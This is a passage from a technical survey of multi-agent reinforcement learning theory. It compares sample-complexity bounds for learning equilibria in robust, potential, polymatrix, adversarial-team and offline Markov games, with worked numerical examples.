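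Cui and colleagues' method finds a CCE from $\widetilde O(m^4H^{10}d^4/\varepsilon^4)$ episodes, where $m$ is the number of agents, $H$ the number of steps and $d$ the largest number of features. The bound has no exponential term, but with ten agents, ten steps and ten features it is $10^{18}$ episodes at $\varepsilon=1$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues' bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and has a better dependence on $d$ and $H$, but it also grows with the number of actions.

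The linearity assumption is also stronger than it looks, because it has to hold for every policy the other agents might use. Wang and colleagues show that if this includes all possible policies, the game is essentially tabular, so the features give no advantage. Both papers therefore require the assumption only for a restricted class of policies. Wang and colleagues use the policies that pick the action with the highest linear score. Cui and colleagues' class depends on the policies their algorithm produces, which makes the assumption harder to check in advance.

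### Games with uncertain transitions

Agents that train in a simulator may face slightly different transition probabilities in the real environment, and a joint policy with a small gap in the simulator may have a large gap in the real environment. In a distributionally robust Markov game, each agent judges a joint policy by the agent's own worst-case value over all transition probabilities within a given distance of the simulator's. The robust gap is the most an agent could add to its worst-case value by deviating.

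Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explains with a small example why the methods above do not apply directly. Suppose one next state is worth 0 and another is worth 1, and the real environment may shift up to 1/2 of the total probability from one to the other. Two joint actions are equally likely. The first leads to the state worth 0, so its worst-case value is 0, and the second leads to the state worth 1, so its worst-case value is 1/2. The average of these worst-case values is 1/4. But if we average the transition probabilities first, each state has probability 1/2, and shifting 1/2 to the state worth 0 makes the worst-case value 0. V-learning works because a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of an agent's payoff, but no estimate from a single transition is unbiased for the worst-case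 payoff.

Wang's method replaces the single transition with a batch. In each round the agents draw a joint action from their current policies, and the simulator returns $n$ next states for it. Every agent computes its own worst-case payoff from the same batch. The remaining bias is at most the range of the next-state values divided by $2\sqrt n$, which does not depend on the number of states. The method finds a Markov policy with a robust gap of at most $\varepsilon$ from

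$$\widetilde O\!\left(\frac{H^5D^4S\max_iA_i}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

transitions, where $D$ is the horizon or the inverse of the smallest allowed shift, whichever is smaller. An earlier method by Shi and colleagues samples every joint action and needs $\widetilde O(H^3DS\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2)$ transitions. If the environment may shift 10% of the probability, then $D = 10$ in the example. With ten actions each, the two bounds are equal for six agents at $\varepsilon=1$, and for eight agents at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Shi and colleagues' bound is lower for fewer agents, and Wang's for more.

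Wang also states the constant, which is at most 8,224. With ten agents and a failure probability of 1%, the guarantee requires up to $1.5\times10^{17}$ transitions at $\varepsilon=1$, compared with $10^{12}$ if we leave out the constant and the logarithm.

*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) avoids the averaging problem by defining the uncertainty differently. Each agent first averages the transition probabilities over the other agents' actions and then considers the worst case, so the value in the example above would be 0. Combined with a separate set of $d$ features for each agent, this definition gives a robust CCE from $\widetilde O(H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4)$ simulator samples, even with infinitely many states. A policy's worst-case value depends on the definition of uncertainty, so the two papers' guarantees are not interchangeable.

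Robust learning from online play is harder because the worst case may lead to states that the training environment almost never produces, and an agent that plays only in that environment may never learn about them. Gai and Shi's online method therefore assumes that the trainer can also make the training environment adversarial, as engineers sometimes do when preparing robots for the real world.

### Whether the sum or the maximum is right

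With a simulator, Q-FTRL finds a CCE from $\widetilde O(H^4S\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2)$ transitions. Chen and colleagues prove that every method needs on the order of $H^4S\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bounds differ by at most a factor of the number of agents, so Q-FTRL is optimal when that number is fixed. The sum is only slightly above the maximum when one agent has 1,000 actions and nine others have two each, but it is 100 times the maximum when 100 agents have ten actions each.

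The sum appears because Q-FTRL tries every action of every agent separately in each round, so each additional agent requires more simulator calls. In V-learning, one play of a joint action gives feedback to all agents at once, and the bound depends on the maximum instead of the sum. However, the number of transitions it needs grows as $H^6$, compared with $H^4$ for Q-FTRL. Chen and colleagues take V-learning's bound as a sign that the maximum is the correct dependence, and conjecture that their lower bound is tight up to logarithmic factors.

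A remark in Wang's paper on robust games narrows the difference. Without uncertainty in the transition probabilities, the method needs a batch of only one next state and finds a Markov CCE from $\widetilde O(H^5S\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2)$ transitions. This bound replaces the sum of the $A_i$ in Q-FTRL's bound with their maximum but adds a factor of $H$, so it is lower when there are more than $H$ agents with equally many actions. A simulator also makes a Markov policy easier to learn, because the method can work backwards, finishing each step before starting on the one before it.

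If the example instead has 100 agents with ten actions each, Q-FTRL and V-learning each need $10^9$ transitions, and Wang's method needs $10^8$. The lower bound is $10^7$, and no published method reaches it.

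## Games in which many players can reach a small Nash gap

The methods of the previous section avoid the curse of multi-agency by learning a CCE instead of a Nash equilibrium, but agents can play a CCE only with a common signal. In some games with special structure, many agents can learn a Nash equilibrium using data or computation that grows with the sum of their action counts. Anyone relying on such a guarantee has to check that the game has the required structure.

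### Markov potential games

A Markov potential game has a function $\Phi$ of the joint policy, the potential, that changes by exactly an agent's own gain whenever that agent alone changes its policy:

$$V_{i,1}^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(s_1) - V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1) = \Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi) \quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

The same $\Phi$ has to work for all agents. The Nash gap is then the most that any one agent can raise the potential by acting alone:

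$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi) = \max_i\,\max_{\pi_i'}\big[\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi)\big].$$

A joint policy that maximises $\Phi$ therefore has a gap of zero. Among the finitely many deterministic joint policies, the one with the highest potential is also a Nash equilibrium, because each player has a deterministic best response and switching to it cannot raise $\Phi$. So potential games always have a deterministic equilibrium, unlike rock-paper-scissors.

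If all agents share one reward, their common value is a potential. Agents with different rewards can also have a potential. Suppose three transmitters each choose channel A, which carries 6 units of data, or channel B, which carries 4, and transmitters on the same channel share it equally. Let a channel with capacity $w$ and $k$ users contribute $w(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k)$ to the potential. The $k$-th user adds $w/k$, which is the share it receives, so when one transmitter switches channels, the potential changes by exactly as much as that transmitter's share.

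If all three transmitters use A, each receives 2 and the potential is 11. If one moves to B, it receives 4, a gain of 2, and the potential rises by the same amount, to 13. The total amount of data rises by 4, from 6 to 10, because the other two transmitters gain 1 each. No transmitter can then gain by moving alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

### Checking that a game has a potential

It is easy to recognise a potential in three cases:

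- All agents have the same reward.
- No agent's action affects which state comes next, and the one-step game in each state has a potential. The expected sum of these potentials over an episode is then a potential for the whole game.
- Each agent moves only its own private state, and its reward is a common function of all states and actions plus a term that depends only on the other agents' states and actions. The agent cannot influence the extra term, so the expected sum of the common function is a potential. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, use this condition and mention electricity markets in which consumers adjust their demand as one application.

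*Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that certifying a potential is hard outside such special cases. Checking each state separately is not enough. Suppose two players each pick left or right, and the game moves to state X if the picks match and to state Y if they don't. The only rewards are 1 for player 1 in X and 1 for player 2 in Y. Immediate rewards never depend on the players' actions, so the one-step game in each state has a constant potential. But the whole game has no potential, because player 1 wants the picks to match and player 2 wants them to differ.

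A cycle of deviations proves that this game has no potential. Player 1 starts on left and player 2 on right. Player 1 gains 1 by switching to right, player 2 then gains 1 by switching to left, player 1 gains 1 by switching back to left, and player 2 gains 1 by switching back to right. A potential would rise by 1 with each switch, or 4 in total, but it would also have to be unchanged because the players are back where they started.

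The same test works in any Markov game if we treat whole policies as single choices. We pick two agents and two policies for each, go through the four combinations by changing one agent's policy at a time until we return to the first, and add up the gains of whichever agent changes its policy. A nonzero sum rules out a potential. Sums of zero for all pairs of deterministic policies would prove that one exists, but an agent with two actions, 100 states and ten steps has $2^{1000}$ deterministic policies, so checking them all is impractical.

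### Nash-CA step by step

Since the gap is the largest one-agent improvement in $\Phi$, we can shrink it by letting one agent improve at a time. Song and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Nash-CA, for coordinate ascent. It starts from any deterministic joint policy $\pi$ and repeats these steps:

1. The agents play $\pi$ for about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and each averages its total reward to estimate its current value.
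2. For each agent $i$ in turn, the others keep their policies fixed while agent $i$ runs a single-agent learning method for about $H^3SA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The result is a new deterministic policy $\hat\pi_i$, which is close to a best response.
3. The agents play $(\hat\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for another $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes or so. Agent $i$'s estimated gain $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two averages.
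4. If the largest $\Delta_i$ exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, that agent switches to its new policy and the next round begins. Otherwise the algorithm returns $\pi$.

Suppose that each average is accurate to within $\varepsilon/8$ and each $\hat\pi_i$ is within $\varepsilon/4$ of a best response. Then $\Delta_i$ is off by at most $\varepsilon/4$, so an agent that switches has a true gain of more than $\varepsilon/4$, and each switch raises $\Phi$ by more than $\varepsilon/4$. Since $\Phi$ lies between 0 and $\Phi_{\max}$, the algorithm stops within about $4\Phi_{\max}/\varepsilon$ rounds. When it stops, every $\hat\pi_i$ has a true gain of at most $3\varepsilon/4$, so no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to a best response.

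Multiplying the rounds by the episodes in each round gives the rate:

$$\frac{\Phi_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\times\frac{H^3S\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\Phi_{\max}H^3S\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

With a shared reward, $\Phi_{\max}$ is at most $H$. In general it is at most $mH$, because we can get from any joint policy to any other by changing one agent at a time, and each change moves $\Phi$ by at most $H$.

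In the previous section's example, with ten agents, ten actions each, $H = 10$, $S = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives up to $10^9$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The full bound has a second term, $\Phi_{\max}H^3S^2\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$, which is $10^{11}$ here and is the larger term when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.01. Both are far below the $10^{18}$ episodes of many-player Nash-VI. The bound assumes the largest possible number of rounds, and many games will need fewer. In the channel example, Nash-CA stops in the second round if its estimates are accurate.

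Nash-CA returns a deterministic equilibrium, which is easy to store and play, and its last round also measures the gap. It does not search for the best equilibrium. Like other methods that update one agent at a time, it gets stuck when reaching a better equilibrium would require two agents to change their policies together.

Song and colleagues also proved that any method needs on the order of $H^2\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a deterministic equilibrium, even when all agents share one reward. The number of episodes must therefore grow with the sum of the action counts, but their upper and lower bounds still differ by a large factor, which includes $1/\varepsilon$.

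### When all agents learn at once

Nash-CA needs agents to take turns, stand still while the others learn, and compare their estimated gains. Independent policy gradient methods avoid this by letting every agent adjust its own policy at the same time. For discounted games, write $d^\pi(s)$ for the discounted share of time that the joint policy spends in state $s$, and $\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)$ for agent $i$'s expected total reward if it takes action $a_i$ in state $s$ and everyone otherwise follows $\pi$. The gradient of the agent's value is

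$$\frac{\partial V_i^\pi}{\partial \pi_i(a_i\mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^\pi(s)\,\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i).$$

In a potential game, this is also the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to agent $i$'s policy, so when all agents take a gradient step at once, they take a joint gradient ascent step on $\Phi$. The steps have to be small, because large ones can lower the potential. If all three transmitters on channel A switched to B at once, each would receive 4/3 instead of 2, and the potential would fall from 11 to about 7.3.

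**From small gradients to small gains.** Climbing stops where the gradient offers no improvement, and in general such a point need not be a best response. For Markov games it is one, by a property that researchers call gradient domination. Let $G_i(\pi)$ be the largest improvement that agent $i$'s gradient predicts for any change of its own policy. Using the averaged advantages $\bar A_i^\pi$ from the third section,

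$$G_i(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi(s)\max_{a_i}\bar A_i^\pi(s,a_i).$$

The third section's bound on an agent's gain then becomes

$$g_i(\pi) \le C\,G_i(\pi),$$

where the mismatch coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between the share of time that the agent would spend in a state by deviating and the share that the current joint policy spends there. This ratio is at most $1/((1-\gamma)\rho_{\min})$, where $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest starting probability of any state. With 100 equally likely starting states and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 10,000. If the game can never start in some state, this limit is infinite, which is why most of the theorems assume that every policy visits every state.

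The rate follows from the same inequality. A suitable gradient step raises the potential in proportion to the square of the predicted improvement. Because the potential is bounded, these squares have a bounded sum, so the average predicted improvement over $T$ steps is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt T$. Reaching an average gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps. Nash-CA takes about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds because each round raises the potential in proportion to $\varepsilon$ rather than $\varepsilon^2$.

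Alatur and colleagues analysed independent mirror descent, in which each agent maximises its expected reward in each state minus a penalty for moving away from its old policy. With a squared-distance penalty, this is a gradient step that ignores how often the agents visit the state. With a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures relative change, the agent multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(\eta\,\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i))$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The KL version is also called natural policy gradient.

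The table lists how the number of iterations grows, omitting its dependence on the horizon and the size of the potential. The last two rows come from different analyses of the same update rule.

| Method | Agents and actions | States and mismatch | Accuracy | Further factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent policy gradient | $m\max_iA_i$ | $\kappa^2S$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | none |
| Mirror descent, squared distance | $\sum_iA_i$ | $\tilde\kappa$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | none |
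| Mirror descent, KL (Alatur and colleagues) | $\sqrt m$ | $\tilde\kappa$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/c$ |
| Mirror descent, KL (Sun and colleagues) | $\sqrt m$ | $M$ | $1/\varepsilon$, after a threshold | $1/(c\,\delta)$ |

Here $\kappa$ is the largest ratio between the share of time any policy spends in a state and that state's starting probability. The variant $\tilde\kappa$ replaces the starting probabilities with the distribution that makes this largest ratio as small as possible, so it never exceeds the number of states $S$. The number $M$ is one divided by the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. With 100 states, all equally likely at the start, and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa^2S$ can reach $10^6$ and $M$ can reach 10,000, but $\tilde\kappa$ is at most 100.

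The KL bound does not depend directly on the action counts, but it has a factor of $1/c$. Roughly, $c$ is the smallest probability that any agent gives to its best actions during training. A multiplicative update raises a tiny probability slowly, so $c$ can be very small if an agent has almost abandoned an action that later becomes the best one. For 100 agents with ten actions each, the squared-distance bound has a factor of 1,000 and the KL bound has a factor of $10/c$, so the KL bound is smaller only if $c$ is above 0.01.

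Sun and colleagues get from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$ by assuming that each agent's best action stays better than its second-best by at least $\delta$. In a one-step game, an update then achieves a fixed fraction of the improvement still available, so each iteration raises the potential in proportion to the gap, as in Nash-CA. If the potential lies between 0 and $\phi_{\max}$, the average gap over $K$ iterations is at most

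$$\frac{2\phi_{\max}}{K}\left(1 + \frac{2\sqrt m}{c\,\delta}\right).$$

With 100 agents, $c = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about $8{,}000\,\phi_{\max}/K$. In games with several states, the faster rate begins only after a finite but unknown number of iterations.

The table assumes that every agent knows its exact $\bar Q_i^\pi$. If agents have to estimate their gradients, each iteration also requires samples. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives bounds of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples with a simulator and $1/\varepsilon^5$ when agents can only play their current policies with some added exploration. Song and colleagues report $1/\varepsilon^6$ for earlier policy gradient methods. Nash-CA's bound of $1/\varepsilon^3$ is still better, so under these bounds agents need more data when they learn simultaneously and independently.

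*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* removes the mismatch coefficient from the bound. If agents hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the average gap falls as $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the length of training. If they update after every step, without restarting the game, it falls as $T^{-2/15}$, so halving the gap requires training about 180 times as long. Both bounds also contain terms that do not shrink with more data. One of these terms measures how much one agent's action can change the transition probabilities, so the guarantee is useful mainly in games where each agent has little influence on the next state.

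Some learning rules work even if the agents don't know what kind of game they are in. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, prove that one such rule converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium both when two agents have opposed rewards and when any number of agents share the same reward. Each agent sees only the state and its own rewards. The remaining error is proportional to how often agents explore at random.

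### Goals that are not sums of rewards

Some goals depend on how often an agent visits each state overall and can't be expressed by a per-step reward, such as spreading visits evenly or matching an expert's visiting pattern. A convex Markov game covers such goals by making each agent's utility a concave function of its occupancy measure, the share of time it spends in each state taking each action. An ordinary Markov game is the special case in which this function is linear.

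Backward induction no longer works in these games, because the worth of visiting a state depends on how often the agent visits it in the rest of play. Nash-CA's single-agent learning step, which relies on ordinary rewards, is therefore not available either. Policy gradients still work, and Barakat and colleagues show that gradient domination survives. Their proof has two steps:

1. Differentiate the agent's utility with respect to its occupancy measure at the current joint policy. The derivative for each state and action serves as a pseudo-reward. If the goal is to spread visits evenly and the utility is the entropy of the visits, the pseudo-reward is about 3.6 for a pair that takes up 1% of the time and about −0.3 for one that takes up half of it.
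2. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the agent's gain in utility is at most its gain in total pseudo-reward. The latter is an ordinary deviation gain, and the usual inequality with the mismatch coefficient applies to it.

A joint policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when no agent can improve by following its own gradient. Barakat and colleagues also let one agent's utility depend on the other agents' occupancy measures, as when a team of robots has to cover an area evenly. If the game has a potential, simultaneous gradient steps reach an average gap of $\varepsilon$ in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, and the sample bounds above apply. The result requires that utilities be smooth and jointly concave in all the agents' occupancy measures, and that every policy visit every state. Agents whose utilities depend on one another's occupancy measures also have to broadcast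 their estimates in each round.

Without a potential, simultaneous gradient steps can cycle, even in a one-step zero-sum game. In *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025) study two players with opposed utilities. They add a small penalty that makes the best response unique and stable, and have the players update alternately or in nested loops. The number of iterations and samples is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, the number of states, the sum of the two action counts and the effective horizon.

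### Games that almost have a potential

Few games have an exact potential, but many come close. In a Markov $\alpha$-potential game, the change in $\Phi$ may differ from the deviating agent's gain by up to $\alpha$. If $\Phi(\pi)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its maximum, then for any deviation by any agent,

$$V_{i}^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}} - V_{i}^{\pi} \;\le\; \Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi) + \alpha \;\le\; \varepsilon + \alpha,$$

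so $\pi$ is an $(\varepsilon+\alpha)$-Nash equilibrium. Every Markov game is an $\alpha$-potential game for some $\alpha$, because a constant $\Phi$ is wrong by no more than the largest possible gain. The guarantee has content only if $\alpha$ is much smaller than that.

The cycle test gives a lower bound on $\alpha$. If the gains around a cycle of four moves add up to 4, the errors of any candidate $\Phi$ must also add up to 4, so at least one error is 1 or more. In the game with states X and Y, $\alpha$ is therefore 1, the largest gain any player can have, so the framework gives no information about the game.

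Guo and colleagues identify two kinds of game with a small $\alpha$. In the first, agents have almost the same reward. If each agent's reward differs from a team reward by at most $\kappa$ per step, we can use the team's value as $\Phi$. Each agent's value then differs from $\Phi$ by at most $\kappa H$ over an episode of $H$ steps. A deviation can change this difference by at most $2\kappa H$, so $\alpha \le 2\kappa H$. With ten steps and $\kappa = 0.01$, $\alpha$ is at most 0.2, compared with a total reward of up to 10.

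The second kind is the Markov congestion game, in which many agents choose among shared resources such as roads, and the total use of each resource affects the next state. The game at each state has a potential, like the channel example, but the whole game may not. When each of $N$ agents accounts for $1/N$ of the traffic, no single agent affects the next state much, so the bound on $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The bound grows in proportion to the number of states and the number of resources.

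For other games, Guo and colleagues bound $\alpha$ with a linear program that searches over functions of states and policies. The program has infinitely many constraints, one for each possible deviation, so solving it exactly is impractical for large games.

An approximate potential also limits how small a Nash gap learning is guaranteed to reach. In Nash-CA, a switch with a true gain above a threshold $\tau$ raises $\Phi$ by at least $\tau - \alpha$. If $\tau$ exceeds $\alpha$, the algorithm stops after at most about $\Phi_{\max}/(\tau-\alpha)$ rounds. If $\tau$ is below $\alpha$, the agents could cycle forever.

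### Agents that see only part of the state

So far, we have assumed that every agent sees the full state. If agents receive only noisy observations, a good policy may depend on an agent's entire history of observations and actions, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Jordan and Kamgarpour obtain a learning guarantee for potential games of this kind by limiting each agent's memory to its last $m$ observations and actions. They treat the agents' memories as the states of a new Markov game and show that this game almost has a potential.

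The guarantee has four assumptions. First, each agent has a private state that only its own actions affect, and the rewards satisfy the condition from the list above. Second, old information has less and less effect on an agent's belief about its state. If the agent takes the same action and makes the same observation from two different beliefs, the distance between them shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\rho$. This holds when states mix quickly enough and observations are noisy enough. Third, every observation has probability at least $\beta$ in every state. Fourth, the policies that occur in training often enough reach the memories that a best response would visit, so that the average ratio of the best response's visit frequency to theirs is at most $\kappa$.

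Under the second assumption, an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the memory game has a gap of at most

$$\varepsilon + 8H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}$$

in the real game, even against agents who remember everything. With 100 steps and $\rho = 1/2$, a memory of 18 steps brings the second term below 1, which is 1% of the largest possible total reward. With only ten steps, getting the same term below 1% of the total would take a memory longer than the episode, so agents would simply remember everything.

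In each round of the algorithm, the agents play a batch of episodes, and each agent estimates its own single-agent problem from its own records. For each memory, it then shifts a little probability towards the action that looks best. The agents never communicate. The number of episodes per round contains the factor $A^{2m+2}/\beta^{2m}$, where $A$ is the largest action count. With two actions, two observations and $m = 18$, this factor alone is at least $10^{22}$. The total number of episodes is quasi-polynomial if $\kappa$ is too, and it does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. At least one of the joint policies from training is guaranteed to be an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, but the guarantee does not identify which one. Jordan and Kamgarpour also ran the algorithm on a shared radio channel and a cooperative grid world, where it converged, and longer memories gave better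 approximations.

### Zero-sum games with pairwise interactions

Agents with opposed interests can also reach a small Nash gap in large groups if they interact only in pairs. In a polymatrix game, each agent plays a separate two-player game with each of its neighbours in a network, choosing one action for all of them, and its payoff is the sum:

$$u_i(\mathbf a) = \sum_{j \text{ next to } i} u_{ij}(a_i,a_j).$$

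The game is zero-sum if the payoffs of all agents always add up to zero. In these games, as in two-player zero-sum games, agents can learn a CCE and then discard the common signal.

Suppose that $\mu$ is an $\varepsilon$-CCE of a one-step game with $m$ agents, and that $\mu_i$ is agent $i$'s marginal. Let $b_i$ be the most that agent $i$ can earn by ignoring the signal while the others follow it. Its payoff from an action $a_i$ is then $\sum_j u_{ij}(a_i,\mu_j)$, which depends on each neighbour's marginal separately and not on how the neighbours coordinate. So $b_i$ stays the same if all agents randomise independently. The CCE condition says that $b_i - u_i(\mu) \le \varepsilon$ for every agent. Adding these inequalities gives

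$$\sum_{i=1}^m b_i - \sum_{i=1}^m u_i(\mu) \le m\varepsilon.$$

The second sum is zero, and it is also zero when the agents play the marginals independently. The left side is therefore the sum of their gains under independent play, so NashConv and the Nash gap are both at most $m\varepsilon$. With two agents, this is the $2\varepsilon$ bound from the fourth section.

The proof also explains why the game of chicken with a passive third player behaves differently. The third player's payoff is minus the drivers' total, which depends on the drivers' joint choice. It is −10.5 under the signal and −10.125 under independent play, although each driver dares with the same probability in both cases. Payoffs are pairwise when, for any fixed action of agent $i$, the effect of agent $j$'s choice on agent $i$'s payoff does not depend on agent $k$'s choice. The third player's payoff is not pairwise, because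 one driver's switch from yielding to daring raises it by 3 when the other driver yields and by 9 when the other driver dares.

*Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) extended this result to games with several states. With three or more agents, the transition probabilities must be a sum of terms that each depend on only one agent's action, as when a random draw decides whose action determines the next state. Games in which one agent controls the transitions in each state also qualify. Agent $i$ then faces the same distribution of future states whether or not the others coordinate their actions within each state, so the argument above applies to the values of whole episodes, provided that the CCE is a Markov policy.

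Park and colleagues mention security as an application. Attackers and defenders interact over particular targets, and the game needs states because a target may be better protected after an attack.

Learning a Nash equilibrium this way takes more data than learning a CCE, because agents must run the CCE method at accuracy $\varepsilon/m$. In the example with ten agents, the best bound for a Markov CCE in the previous section was $10^{11}$ episodes, so the bound for a Nash gap of 1 is $10^{13}$.

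Park and colleagues prove that in discounted games, finding an equilibrium in which each agent follows the same rule at every visit to a state is still PPAD-hard unless the network is a star, where one central agent interacts with all the others and they interact only with it. On a star, the agents reach such an equilibrium by fictitious play, in which each repeatedly best-responds to the others' average past behaviour. For other networks, they give methods that compute an equilibrium whose rules change over time, the fastest in about $1/\varepsilon$ iterations.

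### A team against one adversary

In the last class, a team of agents with one shared reward plays against a single adversary whose reward is the negative of the team's total reward. The class includes two-player zero-sum games, where the team has one member, and games with a shared reward, where the adversary has no influence.

We could treat the team as one player and solve a two-player game, but the team's number of joint actions is the product of its members' action counts, and the solution may require the members to share a signal. Suppose that two team members and an adversary each pick 0 or 1, and the team wins if its members pick the same number and the adversary picks the other one. If the members share a fair coin toss, they can win half the time whatever the adversary does. If they randomise independently, they can guarantee a win at most a quarter of the time, by each tossing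 a fair coin.

Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, find a Nash equilibrium in which everyone acts independently. Their algorithm has two phases:

1. Each team member takes a small gradient step on its own policy, and the adversary then switches to a best response against the whole team. They repeat this many times. The team is in effect improving its worst-case value, and it ends near a point where no small change by any member would help.
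2. The algorithm freezes the team's policy and computes a new policy for the adversary by linear programming.

The second phase is necessary because the adversary's best response is usually not part of an equilibrium. If both team members toss fair coins, always picking 1 is a best response for the adversary. But either member could then raise the team's chance of winning from a quarter to a half by always picking 0, so the Nash gap is 0.25. The adversary also has to toss a fair coin so that nobody has a reason to deviate. Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that if the team's policy is stationary up to a small error, a suitable adversary policy always exists, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium up to a constant multiple of that error. With the team's policy fixed, the conditions on the adversary's policy are linear, so it is easy to find.

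The running time is polynomial in the number of states, the effective horizon, $1/\varepsilon$, and the sum of all action counts. The game must be able to start in every state. Team members can have different rewards as long as they have a potential among themselves for each fixed policy of the adversary. The result bounds computation, assuming exact gradients and best responses, and does not by itself bound how much data a learner would need.

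## Learning from logged play and expert demonstrations

Sometimes agents cannot experiment and must learn from logged data. A bidding firm may have only records of past auctions, and a navigation company only the routes that drivers took. Such data make it hard to find a joint policy with a small Nash gap, because the gap depends on what agents would earn by deviating. Agents who play an equilibrium have no reason to deviate, so records of their play may never contain the deviations needed to estimate the gap, however many records there are.

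### Why the log must contain deviations

A single agent can learn a nearly optimal policy from a log with rewards if the log covers an optimal policy, meaning that everything this policy does also occurs in the log. The learner can be pessimistic and assign a low value to whatever the log does not contain. The optimal policy still gets nearly its true value, so the policy with the highest estimated value is nearly as good.

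*When are Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) uses a one-step example to show that this does not carry over to games. Each cell gives player 1's reward, which player 2 tries to minimize.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Down | not in the log | 0.75 |

The missing reward is 0 in one version of the game, where the only equilibrium is (up, left), and 1 in another, where the only equilibrium is (down, right). The log contains both pairs, so it covers the equilibrium in either version. But the log is identical in the two versions, so the learner cannot tell them apart.

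If the learner chooses (up, left), its duality gap is 0 in the first version and 0.75 in the second. The smallest gap it can guarantee across both versions is 0.25, for example by having both players toss a fair coin, and more data from the same log cannot lower it.

The missing pair is a deviation by one player from the equilibrium. In the first version, it is player 1's switch to down, and in the second, player 2's switch to left. Cui and Du therefore require unilateral coverage: the log must cover every joint policy in which one player follows an equilibrium and the other does anything at all. Write $d_h^{\pi}(s,a,b)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at step $h$ and plays $(a,b)$ there, and $d_h^{\text{log}}$ for the same probability under the policy that produced the log. The coverage coefficient is

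$$C^\star = \max_{h,s,a,b}\ \max_{\pi_1,\pi_2}\ \max\left\{\frac{d_h^{\pi_1^\star,\pi_2}(s,a,b)}{d_h^{\text{log}}(s,a,b)},\ \frac{d_h^{\pi_1,\pi_2^\star}(s,a,b)}{d_h^{\text{log}}(s,a,b)}\right\}.$$

If the game has several equilibria, $C^\star$ is the smallest of their coefficients. If $C^\star$ is finite, the data include every relevant deviation, and if it is also small, none of those deviations is rare in the data.

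Cui and Du prove that no weaker coverage condition suffices in the worst case. Their proof uses games in which the log covers every deterministic deviation well except one, as in the example. A particular game can require less coverage. For instance, if player 1 already earns the largest possible reward at the equilibrium, the learner needs no data on player 1's deviations.

Unilateral coverage requires far fewer joint actions than full coverage. In a one-step, two-player game with a deterministic equilibrium, the log must contain the equilibrium joint action, $A-1$ deviations by player 1 and $B-1$ deviations by player 2. With ten actions each, that is 19 of the 100 joint actions. With ten agents and ten actions each, it is 91 of $10^{10}$. In games with several steps, the log must also cover the states that these deviations lead to, including what happens there when the other agents play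 their equilibrium policies.

### Pessimism for both players

Pessimistic Nash value iteration, the method of Cui and Du, extends the single-agent idea to two-player zero-sum games. It works backwards from the last step:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from the log, as the plug-in method does from simulator data.
2. In each state it builds two tables of player 1's future reward. The lower table subtracts a bonus from each entry and the upper table adds it. In the simplest version the bonus is $4\sqrt{H^2\iota/n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the log contains that joint action in that state and step, and $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor. A joint action that is not in the log gets the lowest possible value in one table and the highest in the other.
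3. It computes an equilibrium of each table. Player 1 takes its policy from the lower table, player 2 takes its policy from the upper table, and the two equilibrium values are passed back to the previous step.

Each player is thus pessimistic from its own point of view. If $\underline v$ and $\overline v$ are the two values at the start, the duality gap is at most $\overline v - \underline v$. The learner can compute this bound from the log, as with the certificate of Nash-VI.

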